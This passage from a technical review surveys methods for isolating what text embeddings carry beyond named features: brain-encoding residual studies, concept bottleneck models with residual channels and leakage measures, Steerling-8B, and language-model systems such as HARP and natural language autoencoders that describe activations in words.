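Nine people had read a chapter of a Harry Potter book in an fMRI scanner, one word every half second. The full ELMo vectors predicted a significant share of the voxels in all eight language and meaning regions that Toneva and colleagues examined. The residual predicted a significant share in only two, the anterior and posterior temporal lobes, on both sides of the brain. Across the whole cortex, the residual predicted about 5–10% of voxels.

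Toneva and colleagues found the same temporal result when they replaced ELMo with GPT-2, and again in six people who watched a full-length film. Results in other regions were less consistent. GPT-2's residual also predicted activity in the angular gyrus and the posterior cingulate, so a region missing from the ELMo results may still process combined meaning. The researchers suggest that their data may have been too weak to detect an effect in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which some theories treat as a centre for combining words.

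Toneva and colleagues also analysed recordings from eight people who read the same chapter during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. The full vectors predicted these recordings well, but the residual did not predict them at any sensor or moment. They propose that the brain maintains combined meaning through activity that uses energy, and so affects blood flow, but is not synchronised enough to produce a magnetic signal.

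The MEG result also suggests that the subtraction left little information about individual words in the residual. The ridge penalty probably left some, because twenty-five word vectors add up to thousands of predictors for a chapter of 5,176 words. But individual words predicted MEG well, so if much of that information had remained, the residual would probably have predicted MEG too. The subtraction was linear, however, and ELMo may also store transformed versions of single words that it could not remove.

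### Removing grammar from BERT

Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, came closer to removing named features. They labelled every sentence in a story for six properties: its length, the depth of its grammatical structure, the sequence of its main phrases, its tense, whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was singular or plural. They subtracted the effect of each property from BERT's vectors for the story's 8,267 words, then used the resulting vectors to predict fMRI recordings from 18 listeners.

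Removing any one property significantly lowered the average prediction score, both across the whole brain and in the language regions, while removing randomly generated labels had no significant effect. A substantial part of the score remained after all six properties were removed. The researchers conclude that brains and BERT share linguistic properties beyond these six.

That is probably true, but removing six coarse labels would leave a lot of information in the embedding in any case. Each property entered the regression as a single column of numbers, and sentence length had only three levels, too few to remove its whole effect. Some of the remaining predictive accuracy could therefore come from the six properties themselves.

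The check on the removal was not strict enough to rule this out. Before the subtraction, classifiers trained on other sentences identified the properties in BERT's vectors 72–94% of the time on average. After it, accuracy fell to 42–52%. For five of the six properties, that was lower than the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. New classifiers trained on the residual would normally learn to guess that label, so these were probably the old classifiers applied to altered vectors. Their failure shows that the original directions no longer identify the properties, but a new classifier might find others that do.

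The drops are also hard to attribute to a single property, because the grammatical numbers of the subject and object were correlated in this story. Removing the subject's number lowered the accuracy of predicting the object's number from 94% to 71%, while removing an unrelated property such as tense lowered it only to about 86%. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that their method also removes whatever correlates with the target property, and they recommend using larger collections of text.

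They then asked which properties explain why BERT's middle layers predict brain activity best. For each layer, they compared how much classifier accuracy fell with how much brain prediction fell. For the whole brain, the correlation between the two drops was about 0.45 for the two properties of sentence structure and 0.22–0.26 for the other four. With only 12 layers to compare, this weakly suggests that structure matters more.

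### Removing letters and sounds

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) took vectors from five models and removed features that have little to do with meaning. Three of the models were trained on text (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two on speech (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper). The removed features were counts of letters and words, a range of measurements of speech sounds, and a measure of the movement on the screen as the words changed. The brain data came from six people who had both read and listened to the same 11 stories in an fMRI scanner.

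In the later language regions, which handle both written and spoken language, the text models kept most of their predictive power. The speech models fell to chance there, whether people were reading or listening. Extending their input from 2 seconds of sound to as much as 64 made no difference.

Early auditory cortex gave the opposite result when people listened. The text models had predicted its activity surprisingly well, but almost entirely through the simple features, since a passage with more letters also takes longer to say and contains more sounds. The speech models kept a significant part of their predictive power after the features were removed, so they apparently represent something about sound that the long list of measurements did not capture.

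Removing the number of letters from BERT's embeddings eliminated 80–100% of their predictive power in early visual cortex during reading, but at most 20% in the later language regions. How much predictive power the residual retains therefore depends on the brain region, and an average over all voxels would hide this difference.

Features labelled "low-level" can also carry information about meaning. One of the speech features recorded which of 858 pairs of neighbouring sounds occurred at each moment. Removing it from BERT reduced prediction performance by 20–40%, even in the later language regions. Oota and colleagues attribute this to short words, which a pair of sounds can nearly identify. If a list of simple features is detailed enough to identify words, removing it also removes some of their meaning. A very long list of questions could have the same effect.

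### When length, position and single words are enough

Length and similar features play a large part in predicting language regions in another widely used set of recordings, though the text models' success in the previous study might suggest that they play little. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed two fMRI experiments in which people read short passages, with one brain image per sentence. Earlier research had found that GPT2-XL explained all the variance in these recordings that was not due to noise.

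Part of that success came from how researchers had split the data. They had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so both sets contained sentences from the same passages. Brain activity changes slowly, so brain images taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built features that recorded only which sentences were close together in the same passage, with no information about language. Under random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. GPT2-XL's early and late layers had predicted best under random splits, but its middle layers predicted best when the researchers kept whole passages together. A test of a question-based residual therefore also has to keep passages together.

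With the better splits, they asked how much of GPT2-XL's predictive power a simpler model $M$ could account for:

$$\Omega(M)=1-\frac{R^2_{M+\mathrm{GPT2}}-R^2_{M}}{R^2_{\mathrm{GPT2}}}$$

This is variance partitioning expressed as a share. The numerator is what GPT2-XL adds to the simpler model, so $\Omega$ is 100% when GPT2-XL adds nothing. They started with each sentence's word count and position in the passage, then added more complex features step by step.

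| Features in the simpler model | Experiment 1 (9 people) | Experiment 2 (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Most of what GPT2-XL predicts in these recordings can thus be predicted without processing words in context. For GPT2-XL with random weights, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98–100% of what the model predicted. Feghhi and colleagues had summed the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. In most layers those vectors share a component that adds up with every token, so the sum encodes sentence length even in an untrained network. Pooling can build length into a text embedding in much the same way.

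GPT2-XL can still improve predictions when the share is high. In the first experiment, adding it to length, position and word vectors raised the average $R^2$ by about a quarter, from 0.0285 to 0.0362. Static word vectors also carry much of a text's topic but are not readable features, so we cannot tell from this study how much a list of questions would have explained.

The experiments were also small, with 384 sentences in the first and 243 in the second. Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger when researchers have many hours of recordings from each person. That would help reconcile their results with those of Toneva and colleagues, who found that meaning beyond single words did predict activity in the temporal lobes, but only in part of the cortex.

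### Surprise and sentence content

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found that the answer depends on the brain region. Eight people had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in an unusually powerful scanner. The simple feature was surprisal, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to each token. Sentences with unexpected words have high surprisal, and people tend to find them harder to process.

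Lepori and colleagues compared how well surprisal predicts brain activity on its own and with added features from the language model Gemma 2. They used the model's ordinary vectors and also the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite such a vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Adding the model's features did not significantly improve prediction in voxels that respond most to difficult sentences or in the middle frontal gyrus. Adding them clearly helped in the temporal language regions and in voxels that respond to abstract or concrete content. In two further datasets, one of which used stories, the gain was again smallest in the middle frontal gyrus and largest in the anterior temporal region.

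Questions about content do not measure how predictable a sentence is. If an embedding encodes predictability, that information could stay in the question-based residual and help to predict frontal regions, and a researcher might mistake it for a subtle kind of meaning. QA-Emb's question about grammatical complexity may capture some of this information, since Benara and colleagues found that the map of its voxel weights strongly resembled the known language network. A researcher can address the problem more directly by adding surprisal itself to the removed features.

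One of the two features that the encoding models selected most often also reflected surface form. It responded only to the first token of a sentence, so its average over $k$ tokens is proportional to $1/k$ and measures length in tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, and their token counts differed because the model splits rare words into pieces. The feature therefore partly measured how unusual the vocabulary was. The other feature responded to descriptions of places and scenes.

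The autoencoder features also predicted the language regions better than QA-Emb did. They may capture content that QA-Emb's questions miss, but the explicit surprisal feature may also have contributed to the difference.

### What the recordings cannot register

A residual may fail to predict brain activity and still carry information. Toneva and colleagues found that the same residual predicted fMRI recordings but not MEG recordings. If they had used only MEG, they might have concluded that ELMo's vectors contained nothing relevant beyond the individual words.

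Fine detail is especially likely to go unnoticed. Lepori and colleagues used an autoencoder that orders its 32,000 features from most general to most specific, and the encoding models relied mainly on the first 128 (0.4%). The more specific features were active in the sentences, so their absence doesn't explain this, although 200 sentences provide little data on rare features. Fine detail would probably make up most of the residual from a good set of questions.

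Most of these recordings come from people following stories, which also limits what they can show. If a residual separates mathematics from chemistry, that difference cannot show up in recordings made during a story that mentions neither. All the removal studies used the internal vectors of language or speech models, computed for short stretches of text or sound, instead of embeddings of whole documents.

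Suppose a residual predicts activity in the temporal lobes, and probes find tense, sarcasm and sentence length in it. Toneva and colleagues point out that any of these could be responsible, as could something nobody has measured. They recommend removing the candidates from the residual as well, in every combination, and checking each time whether the prediction gets worse. This requires labeling the whole text for every candidate, and they warn that even expert linguists might disagree about some of the labels.

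## Models trained with a separate channel for what the concepts miss

The studies so far take a finished embedding and subtract named features from it. Other researchers divide a model before training it, so that one part carries named concepts and a residual channel carries whatever else the task needs. They can scramble the channel or train the same model without it and measure the effect, so it is much easier to establish how useful the channel is than what it contains. Most of this work uses images, and the named features are labelled concepts instead of answers to questions.

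### Why designers add a residual channel

A *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, makes each prediction in two steps. One network takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores a list of named concepts, such as black wings. A second network, often a single linear layer, predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can read the scores and *intervene* by replacing a wrong score with the right one, which should improve the prediction.

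A model restricted to concepts works badly when the concepts don't contain enough information to determine the answer. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) shows this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. The groups served as the concepts. Knowing the right group still leaves five possible classes, so a model restricted to these concepts can be right at most 20% of the time. The bottleneck model was right 11% of the time. Adding a residual channel, which passes unlabelled numbers computed from the same picture to the final predictor, raised this to 60%.

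### Leakage into the residual channel

Ordinary training does not prevent the residual channel from carrying information about the group as well as the details that distinguish classes within it. This is called *leakage*, where information meant for only one part of a representation also appears in another. If the channel repeats the concepts, the final predictor can rely on the channel alone, in which case the readable scores no longer explain the prediction.

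Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways of keeping the residual separate from the concepts. A covariance penalty discourages linear relationships between the two. Whitening transforms all the variables during training so that they become nearly uncorrelated. The third method penalises *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. A helper network estimates it by learning to predict the residual from the concepts, and the main model is trained to make those predictions no better for matching pairs of concepts and residuals than for mismatched ones.

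They then tested each model by tampering with its parts. The table gives the share of CIFAR-100 pictures that each model classified correctly.

| Model | No tampering | Correct concepts | Another picture's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual channel | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| Channel, no separation | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Covariance penalty | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
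| Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Without separation, giving the predictor another picture's concepts lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point, so it was relying almost entirely on the residual. Yet giving it the correct concepts raised its accuracy to 72%, so a researcher who tried only correct concepts might have concluded that the model was using them properly.

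The covariance penalty and whitening barely helped. Removing correlations, like linear erasure, leaves nonlinear traces of the concepts. The covariance penalty's formula also skips the pairing of the first concept with the first residual variable, the second with the second, and so on. Each residual variable could therefore copy one concept without being penalized.

Only the mutual-information penalty made the CIFAR-100 model depend on its concepts. The penalty also worked best on photographs of 200 bird species, where swapping the concepts cut accuracy to 19% with the penalty, 60% with whitening and 75% without separation. But the penalty also lowered accuracy when the concepts were not swapped, from 79% to 76% for birds and from 72% to 67% for grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

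The estimated mutual information also helped predict how well a CIFAR-100 model would respond to correct concepts. It explained 56% to 88% of the variation among models with 4 to 32 residual variables, whereas correlation explained at most 13%. On the bird data, neither measure was consistently better.

### Leakage into the concept scores

Information can also leak into the concept scores. A model might score a crow 0.97 for black wings and a blackbird 0.91. Both scores mean yes, but if the model has learned to give crows the higher score, the final predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. A person reading "black wings: yes" would not know this was happening.

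Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this for concept $i$ with a concepts-task leakage score:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ is the model's score for it, and $y$ is the correct answer to the task. $I$ is mutual information, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. The result is positive when the score gives more information about the answer than the true concept does. A similar measure captures the extra information that concept scores carry about one another.

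To check the measure, Parisini and colleagues replaced each model's concept scores with the true concepts and recorded how far the model then fell short of the accuracy those concepts allow. The correlation between this shortfall and the leakage score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight test settings. When they deleted some concepts from the training data, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Putting more weight on accurate concept scores during training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

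The same problem could affect a residual computed from question answers. CQG-MBQA's classifiers compute their answers from an embedding. Subtracting their raw scores instead of their yes-or-no answers would keep the detail that rounding discards, but if the classifiers were linear, 768 independent scores would completely determine a 768-number embedding. A regression on those scores would then leave no residual, whatever the questions asked. Rounding to yes or no loses detail but limits how much unrelated information the answers can carry.

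Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model on a dataset if its concepts cannot predict the answer and no further labels are available. They acknowledge that a residual channel could supply the missing information, but warn that the model may then bypass its concepts. They also note that there is still no general method for interpreting what such a channel learns.

### The case for allowing leakage

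*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this position would rule out most practical uses. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. Its concepts also cannot fully explain the correct answer, because they do not determine it.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. One is that the residual $R$ supplies the information about the answer $Y$ that the input $X$ contains and the concepts $C$ lack:

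$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

The left side is a theoretical counterpart of the gain that conditional probing measures. The other condition is that information specific to a concept stays in the part of the representation that an intervention changes, with no copy in the residual.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors the model makes when given all the correct concepts. The main test used bird photographs with 22 labelled concepts and a residual channel of 500 unlabelled numbers. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to prevent leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. Giving Espinosa Zarlenga's model correct concepts at test time improved its accuracy further.

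The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. Of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, the models shared an average of 4.3. Two leak-resistant models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and without the added loss the leaky model shared only 2.0.

These results are good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make interventions useless. They are weaker evidence that the 500 numbers contain no copies of the concepts, because the interventions supplied correct concepts, and Zabounidis and colleagues had found that test insufficient. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the second condition too hard to optimise directly, but argues that training will tend to meet it anyway because neural networks favour simple solutions. This is a hypothesis, though the similar weights give it some support.

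The disagreement is partly about what concept models are for. Parisini and colleagues are thinking of a doctor who needs to trace a treatment recommendation to the stated concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept a partial explanation in return for a gain of 26 percentage points. Someone who wants to know what a residual contains needs something else, because even benign leakage may be completely unreadable.

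### Updating the residual when a concept changes

Correcting a concept usually leaves the residual channel unchanged. If a model scores a bird's webbed feet as absent and someone corrects that score, the residual may still contain features that fit a land bird, and these could make the prediction wrong.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the correction spread. For each image, their model predicts an average value for every concept score and residual variable, along with the covariances between them. If a person sets the concept scores to $z_c$, the expected residual becomes

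$$\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the original averages, $\Sigma_{cc}$ holds the covariances among the concepts and $\Sigma_{rc}$ those between residual variables and concepts. This is a regression of the residual on the concepts. Earlier sections used regression to subtract whatever the named features predict, but here the prediction updates the residual. Marcou and colleagues therefore want the residual variables to be related to the concepts without duplicating them, so their residual is not a remainder in the sense of those sections.

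On bird photographs, with 22 of the usual 112 concepts, the model reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without a residual. On animal photographs, with 9 of 85 concepts, it reached 91.8%, compared with 68.4%. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine concepts reached only 76.2%. Since the model with the residual also ends in a linear classifier, it must have used information from the residual.

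Here too, a large residual channel could leave the concepts with little effect on the model's predictions. With 500 residual variables and ordinary training, correcting the concepts hardly changed accuracy on birds. Adding a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss made the corrections effective again.

The main comparisons don't show how much the updating itself contributed. Marcou and colleagues note that concepts and residual variables may vary together from image to image but have little covariance in the prediction for any one image. In that case, correcting a concept would barely change the residual variables.

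### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the same idea to text on a much larger scale. It describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. The model fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of writing strictly one token at a time. Just before the output layer, it splits its internal vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

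The known part $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors that each stand for a named concept. The unknown part $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of vectors for a much larger number of unlabelled concepts. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is $h-\hat k-\hat u$, so the three parts always add up to the original vector $h$, whatever the first two contain. Training therefore has to push information out of the remainder and into the other two parts.

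To make the named concepts, Guide Labs divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages. A language model from Mistral wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each passage, describing things like its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. A sentence encoder turned the tags into embeddings, and a clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups.

The team dropped about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the language model name and describe the rest, and merged near-duplicates until about 33,600 concepts remained. It then added just over 100 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732. The team trained a smaller model to assign these labels and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

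Nine people checked a sample of 100 concepts by looking at words typical of the passages with each label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. A language model also rated how well labels fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, and those from the smaller model averaged 2.94. Missed or wrong labels can leave information about a named concept in the unknown part, just as wrong answers leave information about a question in a residual.

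The training target for the unknown part closely resembles the subtraction in earlier sections. Guide Labs subtracts the vectors of all the concepts a passage is labeled with from $h$ and trains $\hat u$ to match the result. Another loss reduces the covariance between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$. In small versions of Steerling, this covariance fell with more training compute. But the loss constrains only linear relationships, and Zabounidis and colleagues found that a similar penalty did little to prevent leakage.

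Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible token is the exact sum of a contribution from each part. If we call these contributions $a_k$, $a_u$ and $a_\varepsilon$, Guide Labs measures the share that passes through the concepts as

$$\frac{|a_k|+|a_u|}{|a_k|+|a_u|+|a_\varepsilon|}$$

For Steerling-8B, the average share was 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the remainder. Among smaller models spanning three orders of magnitude in computing power, the share tended to rise with scale. That trend predicted 91.5% for Steerling-8B, somewhat more than its actual share. These figures come from the developers' tests of their own system.

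The 87.6% covers known and unknown concepts together, so it does not show how much of a prediction a person could interpret. The formula also ignores signs. If the known part contributes +5 to a token's score, the unknown part −4 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 90%, even though the two concept parts together add only 1 to the score, as much as the remainder.

### Correcting a similarity score

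*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* also combines readable features with a neural network, in this case to judge whether two texts share an author. The readable part, Gram2vec, describes each text by more than 600 frequencies, such as those of function words and pairs of parts of speech. The cosine similarity $s$ between two such descriptions gives a first score. A neural network then learns to predict its error:

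$$r=y-s,\qquad \text{final score}=s+\hat r$$

The correct answer $y$ is 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors, and $\hat r$ is the network's estimate of $r$. The table compares AUC (also called AUROC) scores for Gram2vec, for the neural model LUAR, and for the two combined. For the Russian texts, the researchers used a Russian version of LUAR.

| Texts | Grammatical features | Neural model | Combination |
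|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Russian comments | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The combination recovers most of the neural model's advantage, and the researchers also report how much of each verdict comes from grammar. For a verdict of "same author", their *interpretability confidence* is

$$\frac{1+s}{1+s+|\hat r|}$$

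When the verdict is "different authors", $1-s$ replaces $1+s$. The interpretability confidence averaged 0.65 on Reddit, but it can be about that high even when the correction decides the verdict. For example, with a grammatical similarity of 0, a correction of 0.6 and a same-author threshold of 0.5, the correction alone pushes the score over the threshold, yet the confidence is 0.63. In a real example from fan fiction, a correction of 0.82 reversed the verdict from grammar, and the confidence was still 0.59.

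The correction may also repeat information that the grammatical features already contain, because the network processes both texts directly. When the researchers replaced Gram2vec with a different set of readable features, the new features alone scored only 0.59 on Reddit, but the combination again reached 0.80, so the network apparently makes up for whatever the readable features lack.

This residual is a single number for each pair of texts, not the remainder of a vector. It can show that grammar misses something useful about authorship. But a single text has no residual here, so the residual cannot be used to probe a text for tone or topic.

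### What the channels contain

The CIFAR-100 experiment gives the clearest indication of what a residual channel holds, because the information missing from the concepts is known in advance. With the mutual-information penalty, randomising the residual lowered accuracy to 11%, the same as for the model without a channel. The predictor was evidently taking the group mainly from the concepts and using the residual to choose among the five classes in it. But the residual still carried some information about the group, because accuracy was 8% when the concepts were replaced with another picture's. Those concepts match the right group only about one time in 20, so a residual with no information about the group would allow at most about 5% accuracy.

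Complete separation could also make a residual harder to read. If the residual has to be independent of the group, its values can't belong to particular groups, so the model has to reuse them. The same value might mean "dolphin" among aquatic mammals and "rose" among flowers, and anyone who tried to describe it without knowing the group would find nothing its pictures had in common. The residual of a regression is only uncorrelated with the named features, so it may avoid this problem, but it can still contain nonlinear traces of them.

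There is less evidence for models with richer inputs. Marcou and colleagues plotted the covariances between concepts and residual variables for two animal photographs. Different residual variables were related to different concepts, and the patterns differed between the photographs. They suggest that comparing many such patterns could help identify what each variable encodes, but leave this to future work. A covariance with "has stripes" would show only that a variable varies with that concept, not what information it adds beyond the concepts, which is what makes the channel useful.

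S3BERT, Opitz and Frank's sentence embedding with separate numbers for 15 aspects of meaning, is the closest of these designs to a general text embedding. Its training matches each aspect's numbers to a separate measure of similarity, and keeps the similarity between whole embeddings close to an ordinary sentence encoder's. The remaining 144 numbers, called the residual, therefore have to capture whatever affects the ordinary encoder's scores but isn't covered by the 15 aspects. That could be topic, tone or exact wording, which the training objective does not distinguish.

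Some designers try to turn the channel's contents into new concepts. Marcou and colleagues describe a 2024 method, the incremental residual concept bottleneck model, which learns residual directions and then tries to match them to concepts people can name.

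## Describing residual directions in words

Someone normally has to think of a concept before matching a residual direction to it. A language model can instead propose one by reading texts that lie far apart along the direction and suggesting what separates them. Researchers can then test the suggestion and add it to their list of questions. No published study appears to have done this with the residual of a text embedding, but several systems from 2026 describe the internal vectors of language models in a similar way.

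### A loop of describing and subtracting

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Choose a direction $u$ in the residual, such as the one along which the residuals vary most, and compute each text's position on it, $t_i=u^\top r_i$.
2. Show a language model some texts from both ends and ask it for yes/no questions that separate them.
3. Have a language model that has not seen the positions answer each question for new texts from the whole range, and keep the question whose answers predict the positions best.
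4. Add that question to the set, answer it for every text and compute the residual again.

Suppose a question set covers topics thoroughly but has no question about whether a text tells its reader what to do. One end of a residual direction might hold recipes, manuals and self-help columns, and the other end news reports and encyclopedia entries. A language model could propose "Does the text give instructions?" or, if the sample happened to include many recipes, "Is the text about food?" Checking where new texts fall can show which question fits better. If the first does, instructions for assembling a wardrobe should lie near the recipes and restaurant reviews should not.

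The new texts have to come from the whole range because comparing only the ends exaggerates weak relationships. Suppose a graded property and the position both follow bell curves, and the property explains only 9% of the variation in position. The average text in the top 1% will differ from the average text in the bottom 1% by 1.6 standard deviations of that property. A language model given only those texts could easily mistake the property for the main difference.

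When a regression includes the new question, the total squared length of the residuals falls by

$$\lVert R\rVert^2-\lVert R_{\text{new}}\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert R^\top\tilde q\rVert^2}{\lVert\tilde q\rVert^2}$$

where $\tilde q$ is the part of the new answers that the old answers do not predict. If the new question merely rephrases an old one and still shrinks the residual, the language model had probably answered the old one badly.

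The loop resembles Benara and colleagues' suggestion to generate new questions for QA-Emb from the examples with the highest prediction error. They compare this to gradient boosting, which adds simple models one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors. Their prompts for the brain study did not include this step.

Applied to an embedding, their approach would select the texts with the longest residuals, regardless of direction. A sonnet and a tax form might both have long residuals for unrelated reasons, and a question that covers both would probably be vague. Choosing a direction first groups texts whose embeddings differ in the same way from predictions based on the existing questions.

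Clustering and classification models often have long vectors as parameters, which are hard to interpret. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces some of these parameters with readable predicates, such as "asks about COVID symptoms", that are either true or false of each text. Zhong and colleagues tested the method on problems for which they already knew the best predicates.

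A researcher could run the same kind of test on a residual by deleting the question about dialogue from the set, recomputing the residual and checking whether the loop proposes dialogue again. If the loop cannot recover the deleted question, its failure to find other missing questions is weak evidence that none are missing.

### HARP

The closest working system is HARP, which Balasubramanian and Feizi introduced in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026). It describes *activations*, the internal vectors that a language model computes for each token. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an agent with a set of tools, receives a vector from Gemma 2 9B and has to identify the concepts in it without seeing the original text.

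To build a database for the agent, Balasubramanian and Feizi ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma. They stored each token's vector with its surrounding text, which gave 26 million pairs, and subtracted the average vector from every stored vector. Before each search, the program also deletes the ten strongest directions from the query, because they carry little specific content and would otherwise bring up similar passages each time.

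The agent retrieves about ten stored vectors most similar to its target and reads the text around them. If several passages concern music, it averages their vectors, and it can subtract the average for passages on other subjects. It then deletes the resulting direction from the target and searches again with the remainder. If music still dominates the results, the agent tries other examples or deletes three to five directions. Once the theme has gone, it uses the new results to choose the next concept, such as record charts.

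A theme can disappear even if the agent has misnamed it, so its disappearance is limited evidence for the name. If the agent deletes the average of the retrieved vectors, the remainder's average similarity to those vectors is zero by construction, whatever the agent has called them. The check can show that the direction covers what the passages have in common, but "music" may still be the wrong word for it. The agent also has to return a fixed number of concepts, and it is instructed to accept one that fails the check if its attempts to improve that concept fail too.

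In the main test, HARP named five concepts from a passage's average activation, which is fairly similar to a text embedding. The passages were 200 summaries of US bills and 200 short Wikipedia extracts. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about a vector inserted into it. Another language model scored how well each method's list of concepts covered the passage's main concepts. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times the autoencoder's and 1.6 times the oracle's.

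The table also shows each method's redundancy score, the share of concepts after the first that nearly repeat an earlier one. The last two columns come from a separate test in which each method had to detect ten given concepts, such as references to the data format JSON. The hard cases compare texts that contain the concept with closely related texts that don't.

| Method | Redundancy, bills | Redundancy, Wikipedia | Detection AUROC, all cases | Detection AUROC, hard cases |
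|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | below about 0.10 | below about 0.10 | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Sparse autoencoder | below about 0.10 | below about 0.10 | 0.704 | 0.693 |
| Activation oracle | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.877 | 0.756 |

HARP probably has low redundancy largely because it deletes each concept before looking for the next. The oracle produced more redundant concepts, even though it was instructed to make them distinct. Each concept should also be deleted before looking for the next when describing a residual, because otherwise the strongest missing property could dominate one description after another.

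The detection results are less informative about the loop, because HARP built its directions for that test from contrasting sentences the agent had written, without searching the database. It also used the highest score of any token in a text, while the oracle received only an average over the text. Each concept had just two to eight hard counterexamples.

HARP initially did badly on the bills because its database contained few legal documents, so even the nearest passages missed the bills' subjects. Adding a small set of other legal documents fixed this. The loop has the same weakness. If the collection contains no contracts, nobody will discover from it that a residual direction separates two kinds of contract.

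A researcher could apply HARP to a question-based residual by filling the database with residuals of text embeddings, but some settings would have to change. Under its instructions, the agent treats punctuation, articles and pronouns as noise, but surface form may be a large part of what the questions miss. HARP also ignores the ten strongest directions in every search, and in a residual these could be the most interesting.

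### Turning a vector into text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without a database. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it from two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and computes an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation.

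Both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries alone, and reached 0.6–0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

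The remaining 20–40% of the variance is in $h-\hat h$, another kind of residual, which holds whatever the reconstructor could not recover from the description. A property can end up there because the verbalizer left it out, or because the reconstructor failed to use a sentence that states it plainly. The properties the verbalizer mentions can also vary each time, whereas a question set covers the same ones for every text. A large residual therefore does not show that the missing content cannot be put into words.

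Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, the description of its activation suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

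The descriptions also contain many false claims. They are more reliable about themes than about details, so a description might correctly mention Korean historical records but name a source that the text never cites. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Averaging activations changes what their descriptions reveal, which matters because many text embeddings are averages. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) described averages over progressively longer stretches of text. As the stretches grew, a secret word that showed up mainly at one position became harder to recover, while signs that the model had made something up became easier to detect until the stretch extended beyond the invented passage. A description of a whole-text embedding will therefore tend to favour properties that run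 through the text. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version on averages of up to 256 activations, which recovered more from long stretches than their other versions did.

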